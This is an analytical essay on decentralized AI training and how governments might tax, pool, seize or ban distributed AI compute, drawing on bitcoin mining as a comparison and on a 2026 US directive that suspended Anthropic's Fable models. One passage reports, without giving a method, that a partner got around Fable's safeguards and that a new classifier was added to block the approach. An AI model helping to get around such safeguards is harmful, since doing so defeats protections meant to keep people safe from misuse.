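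Decentralized training uses machines that a community contributes, with no central body coordinating them. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged that no system had fully achieved this by 2025, and the largest runs since then have also had some central coordination. In practice, the more useful test is whether many independent owners supply the machines.

How many owners a government has to deal with depends on whether a training run is decentralized. According to Transformer, only around a dozen companies own enough data center compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), even if they combine several sites. A government can approach each of these companies directly, whereas a decentralized run may involve dozens of owners in several countries, each with a few machines.

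### How low-communication training works

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the usual training method, in which sites exchange results after every batch. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which each site takes 4 seconds to process a batch and then 60 seconds to exchange the results, so the chips spend 6.25% of their time training. Newer methods therefore let each site work alone for longer. If the sites exchange results once every 500 batches, or about every 33 minutes, the chips spend 97% of their time training.

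*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model with 72 billion weights was trained across multiple sites. Each cycle begins with an identical copy of the model at every site, usually on eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each site trains its copy for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, on its own portion of the text. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives 72 billion differences.

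Sending all the differences at full precision would take 288 gigabytes. The software instead divides them into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. It stores each of those in 14 bits, with 2 for its approximate value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, so each site uploads about 2 gigabytes. The site also saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

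Every site then downloads the other sites' updates, averages them, and applies the average to the weights that all the sites started the round with. This makes the copies identical again, and the next round begins. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

### What is lost as sites multiply

Even when the chips stay busy, training across separate sites is less efficient than training at one. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they work alone, and averaging them isn't the same as training one model on all the text. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites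 would need about six times the compute of a centralized one.

That last figure is an extrapolation, and some evidence suggests a smaller loss. Kryś and colleagues draw on the same study but emphasize that low-communication training sometimes beat the ordinary method and worked better as models grew. Both accounts could be right for different numbers of sites, but nobody has tried training a large model across 10,000 sites.

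Training also suffers when sites drop out or respond late. In tests on models with about a billion weights, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, found that training suffered when fewer than roughly 85% of machines took part in the averaging. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a different method on a single chip and saw quality fall sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. The methods are too different to compare the two thresholds, but both networks could lose a few machines without much harm. If a government disconnected most of the machines, the rest could not continue training as before.

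### How large decentralized runs have become

The table compares four decentralized runs with Marin, an open research project that uses one operator's chips. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the six-operations rule.

| Run | Weights | Machines | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved contributors only | 2.9 × 10²³ |
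| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at a time | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Marin (2026), one operator | 535 billion, of which 23 billion are active for each token | 792 chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (planned) |

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% before further tuning. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6% in the same comparison, though it did better on some other tests. Covenant-72B is therefore an achievement for a model trained on scattered machines, but it is about three years behind the frontier. Pluralis-8B used much weaker hardware, mainly consumer graphics cards, and got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a centralized system would have.

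In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used in decentralized runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so the gap would have closed in five and a half years if both trends had continued. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest decentralized run would now be near 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and no larger decentralized run seems to have finished since. If frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

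Stanford's Marin project is a better guide to what a government could do with a modest number of chips. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin's training run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, or 792 in total, and should take about three months. The run would use nearly six times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Two weeks in, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was going "almost boringly well". A state that can get that many modern chips into one building has little reason to train a model on chips spread across many locations.

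Decentralized networks could still grow much larger. Epoch AI values the equipment behind the bitcoin network at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site large enough for a frontier run. Bitcoin shows that payments can persuade scattered owners to install that much hardware. But bitcoin's software pays miners automatically in new coins, while an AI network has to find customers or investors to pay its contributors.

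### AI compute and mining compared

A government can get hold of AI compute at the same points as mining, but it doesn't have the same power at each.

| Point of control | Bitcoin mining | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Rigs that do little except mine | General-purpose chips that can run many models and other programs |
| Power | The price decides whether rigs run | The price matters much less, but disconnection still works |
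| Network link | Small amounts of data | Fast, steady links for training, much less for most inference |
| Operator | None for the ledger, and miners can change pools | Usually a company or coordinator that admits machines and combines their work |
| Output | Coins that only the holder of a key can spend | Weights that anybody with access can copy, and answers |

AI hardware is more useful to a state than mining hardware. Officials who seize a mining rig can mine with it, sell it or destroy it. With an AI chip they can also translate documents, write software or simulate a weapon, and switch between these jobs the same day. This flexibility also makes AI hardware harder to regulate. A customs officer can tell that a mining rig is for mining, but not whether a graphics card is for gaming or AI. Graphics cards sold mainly for gaming, the Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090, made up 55% of the contributed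 machines in Pluralis-8B.

Electricity prices give a government less influence over AI than over mining. Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1 kilowatt including cooling. It would then earn $2,000 per MWh of electricity, more than 30 times what the newest mining rig in the earlier examples earned in December 2026. Iran's export tariff of about $100 per MWh would take only 5% of that revenue. A subsidized tariff would also do little to attract AI owners, who care more about getting chips.

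Training needs a much better network connection than mining does. Machines could join the training of Pluralis-8B only if they had a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, so a national internet shutdown would remove a country's contributors at once. Inference usually sends only text over the network. A downloaded model can keep running on local chips when the country's foreign connections are down, which is valuable to a government that expects sanctions to cut it off from foreign AI services.

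The biggest difference is that Bitcoin has no operator, while Pluralis-8B was run by a company, Pluralis Research, whose service decided which machines could join. The service issued each machine a digital credential that expired, so the company could remove a contributor by refusing to renew it. Only company machines held the first and last parts of the model or did the averaging. Over the run, 612 clients asked to join and the service admitted 208. It turned most of the others away because the run was full.

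Covenant-72B was more open, but it still used a validator, a program that scored the sites' updates and chose which ones to include. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates at a time and 16.9 contributed to the result. A government with legal authority over whoever operates such a service can shut down or redirect the run. A sanctioned government usually won't have that authority, because the operator is likely to be abroad. The operator's own government may also order it to exclude the sanctioned country's machines.

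### Taking a model without taking anything away

A government can copy a model's weights without depriving its makers of them, whereas a miner who surrenders a coin no longer has it. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under a license that lets anyone download and use it, so a government can have the same model as its makers without registering, taxing or raiding anybody, and the makers may never find out.

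Freely downloadable models make a decentralized training run much less attractive to capture. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of these downloadable models were trained centrally. A government that took over the whole Covenant-72B network would get a model far weaker than ones it could download for free.

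A sanctioned state can download free model weights, but not the chips to run them. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. That may be enough for a small office, but a ministry that wants to process millions of documents needs many machines. The state also can't use weights to pay for imports. Free models therefore make chip time more valuable to it, because it can do more with any hardware it can claim.

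### Networks that never assemble the full weights

To keep contributors from copying the model they help train, some developers divide its layers into consecutive stages and give each machine one stage rather than a full copy. A batch of text passes through the stages in order, and corrections pass back in reverse. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, and no contributor held more than one at a time.

A contributor could still leave, rejoin in a different stage, and eventually collect all the parts. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make parts from different times incompatible. Let V be the weights at the end of one stage and U those at the start of the next. The network picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, then replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The two changes cancel, since VT × T⁻¹U = VU, so the model works as before. The network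 then discards T and repeats the process with a new one, so a V copied before a change doesn't work with a U copied after it.

In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 of these changes had almost no effect on quality. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the text needed to train one from scratch. Whether the method works as well on much larger models is unknown.

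For a government, this makes a model more like a coin, because somebody can control access to it. Long and colleagues want this control so that the network can charge for the model and share the revenue with contributors. A government could tax the revenue of contributors who live in its country, much as Russia taxes miners. It could also become a customer, but the network could refuse to serve it, which isn't possible with an open model.

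The protection has limits against a state because it assumes an attacker with only a small fraction of the machines. Parts of the model from the same moment fit together, so a government with legal power over machines in every stage might be able to combine them without repairing anything. The operator can be an easier target. In Pluralis-8B, the company had its own machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of the weights so that new contributors could start from them. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but the company could presumably have assembled them, and a court could have ordered it to.

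### A levy on chip time

Of the four forms of co-optation, taking a share of private output changes the most when it moves from mining to AI. Most of the answers an AI chip produces are useful only to the customer who asked for them, so a government would do better to claim a share of the chip's time. Suppose a country has 16,000 registered AI chips and requires their owners to give the state 20% of their hours. In a 30-day month it would get:

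16,000 chips × 720 hours × 20% = 2,304,000 chip-hours

That equals 3,200 chips running all month. At the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the time is worth about $4.6 million. A government that can freely rent compute abroad might prefer to tax the owners in cash and rent what it needs, but one under sanctions may have no one to rent from.

The levy yields enough total chip-hours for some serious training. Covenant-72B's schedule implies that its training took roughly 260,000 chip-hours, so a month's levy on equally fast chips would cover almost nine such runs. But the hours are scattered. Suppose the 16,000 chips belong to 500 owners with 32 each, and the state uses every chip for a fifth of the day, or 4.8 hours.

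Inference works well under this arrangement. If a model needs eight chips, the levy supplies the equivalent of 400 copies running around the clock. The state can load the model at each site when that site's hours begin and send each copy a separate batch of documents to translate or code to check. If one owner's machines fail, the state can send that batch to another site without affecting the other copies. A model too large for one owner's machines can run across several owners' machines. Toth and Oprisa tested a system that served a load of 75.8 billion weights from three machines over the public internet, though they were testing the serving system and didn't use a trained model of that size.

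A single training run would waste much of this chip time. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that 500 sites would need about 3.4 times as much compute as one, so the 2.3 million chip-hours would do the work of fewer than 700,000. The short daily slots could waste even more. In Pluralis-8B, a machine that arrived with outdated weights had to follow the run for 500 steps before its own work counted. At the run's average speed, that took seven or eight hours, so a machine available for 4.8 hours a day would never contribute. Faster catch-up methods exist, and the state could instead take six full days a month from each owner, but neither would reduce the number of sites.

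The largest models are out of reach in any case. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, about as many as the country in this example has, and used them full-time in one tightly connected cluster. Just 54 days of that run used 21 million chip-hours, more than the levy would provide in nine months. Even in that cluster, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. The frontier has moved since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. If the state's 3,200 levied chips were H100s, they would have about one-sixth of 1% of that computing power.

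The state could avoid most of these problems by taking 3,200 chips in one data center and leaving the other owners alone. That is four times as many chips as Marin uses, so the state could train a model of that size in about three weeks if the chips were equally fast. But it would then be seizing a cluster rather than a distributed network. One owner would bear the entire cost, and the plan would work only if somebody had already built a data center that large.

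Many jobs fall between inference and a large training run. A state could use each site to adapt an existing model to a local language or to train a small speech-recognition model. It could also spread part of reinforcement learning across sites. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and Kryś and colleagues explain that the sites only have to send back the text and its scores. A central cluster then updates the weights. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project of this kind, the distributed machines did four times as much computing as the central ones. Later tests suggested that the resulting model was slightly worse than the one it started from, although the decentralized setup may not have been the reason.

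Chip time is also becoming more useful for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A mining rig, by contrast, earns fewer coins whenever the rest of the network grows. A government that claimed a fixed number of chip-hours could expect to get more work out of them each year, as long as better models kept becoming available to download.

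## Would a government capture distributed AI compute or ban it?

A government can claim chip time only from owners it can find and pressure, and people who build decentralized AI want to make that impossible. When a few companies own most AI chips, officials can stop a model or take it over just by contacting those companies. If thousands of people in many countries own the chips, the builders argue, a government has no single company to threaten. The US government gave them an example in June 2026.

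### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

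The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that takes effect immediately and tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group critical of AI licensing, points out that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

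The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even on American soil. But Fable users receive only answers, not the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

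In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers more than it supports blocking all foreign users. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

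The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws. It later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

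On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to joint research, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. The company presented this as an expansion of existing cooperation and did not disclose how much compute it would provide. Still, a dispute that began with suppression ended with the government gaining access to some of the company's machines and staff.

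OpenAI was also working closely with the government. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after an official request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that OpenAI wanted the government to take a 5% stake in the company.

### Would decentralization have kept Fable running?

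The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reports reactions from people who fund and build decentralized AI. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in such projects, said the public's access to AI depends on the will of big companies and "the whim of the government". Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, warned that Washington had shown it could ban any American internet product. The token of Bittensor, a decentralized AI network, rose as much as 30% within 12 hours of the shutdown but soon lost much of the gain.

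The shutdown is weaker evidence for spreading out chips than these reactions suggest. Customers could already reach Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and one letter to Anthropic removed it from all three. Running the model on thousands of privately owned machines would not have helped either, as long as Anthropic held the weights and decided who could use them. A public copy of the weights would have helped, because a letter to the developer cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, as they have with models like Kimi.

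The best case for decentralization therefore combines open weights with a network anybody can join. Polosukhin wants such a network to run inference inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that can prove which program ran without exposing the data. NEAR estimates that this adds a few percent to the computing required. A government could still shut down machines in its territory, but it could not read the requests or block only the ones it disliked, and customers could switch to machines elsewhere. The network would still depend on a few chipmakers, because an enclave's proof normally relies on keys that the chipmaker installs.

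Some investors doubt that decentralized AI can compete. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data company Sentora, said the gap between decentralized and centralized models had widened and the idea had never found a market. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly pointed to the overhead of coordinating machines over the internet and to the big companies' better data. He thinks crypto networks will mostly help people run existing open models cheaply and privately.

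The training record supports the critics, since Covenant-72B was about three years behind the frontier. Brukhman's best evidence is that Chinese open-weight models score within a few percentage points of the best closed ones. But companies trained most of those models centrally before releasing the weights, so the scores are better evidence for open release than for decentralized training.

Bitcoin Magazine's *AI's Bitcoin Moment* reports a bolder forecast by Ben Lilly, an investment newsletter writer. Lilly expects governments to try to ban open models and fail, as they did with bitcoin. Bitcoin did survive, but Lilly also describes the industry moving toward clearer American rules, which looks more like co-optation than a defeat for the government. And China's ban cut the country's share of mining by about three-quarters, so a government can get much of what it wants at home even if the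 network survives elsewhere.

Mining also shows that a government doesn't need to control a whole network to benefit from it. Russia can't control the bitcoin network, but it can make a mining farm in Siberia register, report its coins and pay tax. It could likewise license or tax individual owners of AI chips, or rent their machines.

### Four ways to claim chip time

| Route | What exists | What is planned or untried | Who owns the machines |
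|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with a duty to supply hours | Cloud companies' records of who used which chips | The duty itself | Companies and individuals |
| State-run pooling, as in China | A national platform that monitors and assigns work to linked data centers | A fully integrated network | State-owned and private operators |
| Subsidized pool, as in India | Cheap chip time for approved users | Further expansion | Mostly private cloud companies |
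| Emergency powers | General laws on priority orders and requisition | Using them to take AI chips | Whoever owned them before |

A duty to supply computing hours to the state would be the closest equivalent to Iran's compulsory sale of coins. No country seems to have such a duty, but much of the information it would need already exists. Cloud companies record chip types and chip-hours for billing (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 US executive order also required reports on very large computing clusters, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, so it would have missed every contributor to Covenant-72B.

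Cloud records do not cover chips that an owner keeps and uses privately. Electricity meters can reveal a large site, but they can't show what it is doing. Ansari gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. A bitcoin farm of 41 Antminer S21 XPs uses the same amount. Meters built into the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

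Even so, a professional AI owner would have more reason to register than an Iranian miner. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $300,000 and earns $2 per chip-hour, or about $140,000 a year if it runs constantly. Giving the state 20% of its hours would cost the owner $28,000 a year. If the only penalty for hiding is confiscation, registering becomes cheaper than hiding once the yearly chance of detection exceeds about 9%. For the Iranian owner of an S21 XP at October's hashprice, that threshold was over 100%.

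Cheap graphics cards would be harder to bring onto a register. If a $2,000 card earns 40 cents an hour, the same duty costs its owner about $700 a year, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 35% before registering made financial sense. A register would therefore probably cover commercial data centers and miss many home contributors. The duty might also lead companies to install their next chips abroad.

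China has gone furthest in linking separate data centers into a state-run pool. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) describes an industry ministry plan to make computing power easier to use, regardless of who provides it. Ten provincial-level regions joined the national platform in August 2025, according to Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025).

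CGTN (2026) reported that by March 2026 the monitoring and dispatch platform covered about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. The connected machines had a nominal capacity equal to about 1.4 million H100 chips. If the government reserved 1% of that capacity, it would get the equivalent of about 14,000 chips, more than four times the 3,200 that the levy in the earlier example would yield.

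But official descriptions of the network emphasize selling computing power and mention no duty to give the state any. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 200 service providers and 10,000 business users on the platform's marketplace. China built more data centers than it could fill, and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes the network as a way to sell the unused capacity. Delays between sites and incompatible Nvidia and Huawei software make that harder. A spokesperson for China's planning agency said market forces would play the decisive role (Zhang 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

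The network is also fairly concentrated. It connects 31 regions, but more than 80% of its capacity is in eight hubs. State-owned telecom companies run some of the data centers, and the government's ability to direct them isn't evidence that it can direct independent owners. China could still impose a duty later more easily than most countries, because the platform already shows officials where spare capacity is and can send work there.

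The network is unfinished. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (People's Daily, October 2026) still listed building it among the tasks in new central guidelines.

India pays private owners instead of taking their chip time. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private cloud companies bid to rent out chips in their own data centers. The government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the program had more than 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour.

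This is the clearest working example of a government using independently owned AI machines. The owners join because they get customers, so officials don't have to search for hidden chips. But the subsidy has to come out of the budget, and paying 40% of a $2 hourly rent on 10,000 chips running all year would cost about $70 million. A sanctioned state might be able to pay that in local money, but the owners would still need foreign currency to buy more chips.

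The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents make companies fill defense orders before commercial ones. The Biden administration relied on it for the 2023 reporting rule. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 goes further and lets officials requisition civilian property during a mobilization, with compensation. Neither government seems to have used these laws to take over AI chips.

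A priority order would work well with a big cloud company, which could move other customers aside within hours. With 500 small owners, officials would have to issue 500 orders and check that each owner complied. Requisition also causes harm after the emergency, because people who have lost their machines once are reluctant to buy new ones. Requisition makes the most sense in a war, when a government cares more about the next few months than about future investment.

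### How open models change what is worth taking

The best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

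How far open models lag depends partly on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months, which makes a gap of a few months more credible. But neither estimate counts models that companies keep private, so a government with access to those could be further ahead.

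The gap between open and closed models used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave Meta's open model Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. No open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. By December, DeepSeek's open V3 scored almost the same as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model.

A short lag between the best closed models and the best free ones makes seizing machines for training much less worthwhile. Suppose a government takes over a cluster and spends three months training a model. If the lag stays the same, the best free model at the end will be about as good as the best closed model was at the start. The government would have to match that closed model just to do as well as a free download. For most purposes it would do better to download a model, adapt it to its own language and needs, and use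 the cluster to run it.

The supply of free open models could end, however. In July 2026 Washington was discussing restrictions on them, and more than 100 companies signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposing the restrictions. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, but they could also decide to keep their best models closed. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if that happens, because it would give people another way to get capable models. A government worried about losing access might therefore want some training capacity in reserve.

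### Do limits on chips still work?

A government with free model weights still needs chips to run them. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips remain relevant because better methods of training across sites change where the chips can be but still require large numbers of them. They also expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can copy any method that decentralized developers invent. They made this forecast in 2025, and events since then have fit it.

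An article in Lawfare gives three reasons for governing AI through chips. Large numbers of advanced chips are hard to buy or use secretly, governments can control who gets them, and officials can count them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers quoted by Transformer, add that governments can follow big companies' chip purchases even if the chips are spread across many sites. Anybody linking secret data centers would also need a lot of visible fiber-optic construction. This last point is weaker for reinforcement learning, because its sites exchange less data.

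Counting chips is also harder if developers deliberately split them up. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how a developer could arrange hardware to stay outside registration rules. It recommends tracking individual chips, encouraging whistleblowers, auditing accounts, and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. These measures are most useful against a company that needs thousands of chips, and would do much less to find one person with a graphics card.

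China's experience suggests that limits on chips do more to restrict how much AI a country can run than how good its best model is. Its AI computing capacity in June 2026 was equivalent on paper to about 2.2 million H100s, up 177% in a year but only about as much as Google's TPU chip shipments in a single quarter. Yet a Chinese company made the best open model in the world. However, export controls are only one reason for China's lower capacity, and US officials say Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

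### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that the whole debate wrongly treats AI as a separate technology that a government can isolate and control. AI is built from chips, networks, data and software that people also use for everything else. He therefore thinks policies that try to control AI as a general capability either don't work or give the state enormous power over computing. Mueller would instead regulate particular uses. A government could set rules for software that diagnoses patients, for example, without licensing the chips it runs on.

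This argument is stronger against AI rules than against mining rules, which affect only specialized rigs. Rules covering every machine able to help train Pluralis-8B would have included ordinary gaming computers. As people spread AI work across more of these machines, a government would have to monitor more of ordinary computing.

Mueller's conclusion is too strong for a government with modest aims, though. India gets useful chip time without controlling data or software, and the United States made Fable unavailable worldwide with a single letter. A state that wants 3,000 chips' worth of computing doesn't have to find every chip in the country. Mueller's objection is much harder to answer when a government wants to make sure nobody can run a certain kind of model.

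### Three governments

A sanctioned government with few AI chips would probably try to capture what compute it could, since chips are much harder for it to get than models. It would do best to register commercial owners, claim or rent a moderate share of their chips' computing time, and use that time for inference. Confiscating the chips would give it more computing power at first, but importers would then stop taking the risk of bringing in new ones.

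This government might also let owners rent chips to foreign customers for cryptocurrency. At $2 an hour each, 1,000 chips running all year would earn $17.5 million and use about one megawatt. If Iran had a 0.2% share of world mining and bitcoin were at $80,000, all its miners together would earn about $26 million a year. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because foreign customers could face secondary sanctions and a network's operator could exclude the country. Officials would also have to decide whether they needed the foreign currency more than the computing.

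Such a government would still suppress some AI use. Owners who hid their chips would deprive it of computing time, and it might not want dissidents to have private access to a capable model. The result would probably resemble Iran's mix of licences and raids, except that expensive AI servers should be easier to license than mining rigs were.

The United States is rich in chips, so it has little reason to capture a decentralized network. Covenant-72B ran on an average of fewer than 140 chips at a time. Washington can get far more from one agreement with a large company, as Anthropic's promise of compute illustrates. I expect it to keep working through the big companies and mostly ignore decentralized networks, unless one starts running models that officials consider dangerous.

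Pressuring big companies also has drawbacks. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the June directive undermined the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad when other countries increasingly want their own systems. Foreign customers who fear another sudden shutdown have a reason to choose open models and local chips. If enough of them do, a US order to an American company will affect fewer people.

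A government that thinks a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid has the strongest reason to ban the model. Taking a share of the chips would not solve the problem, because the model could still run on the rest. The government could forbid large data centers to run it and punish companies that disobeyed. This would prevent much of the model's use, because serving an open model to many users usually takes specialized chips in large clusters, as Kryś and colleagues note. The government would lose this control if the model ran on a network of independent machines with no operator.

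How well such a ban works depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A partial ban on mining was good enough for China's purposes, but a ban that stopped three-quarters of the uses of a dangerous model could still fail if one user could cause a disaster. Qureshi, a crypto investor, worries about this and does not want North Korea to have a model like Mythos. A model released with open weights can't be recalled, so this government would have to act before release and persuade other countries to do the same.

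A government might also want the model for itself. In June 2026 the US government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on everyone else. A government that fears a model may therefore license it to users it trusts and suppress it elsewhere. That is easy while one company holds the weights, but once the weights are public, the government can enforce its licences only where it can find the machines.
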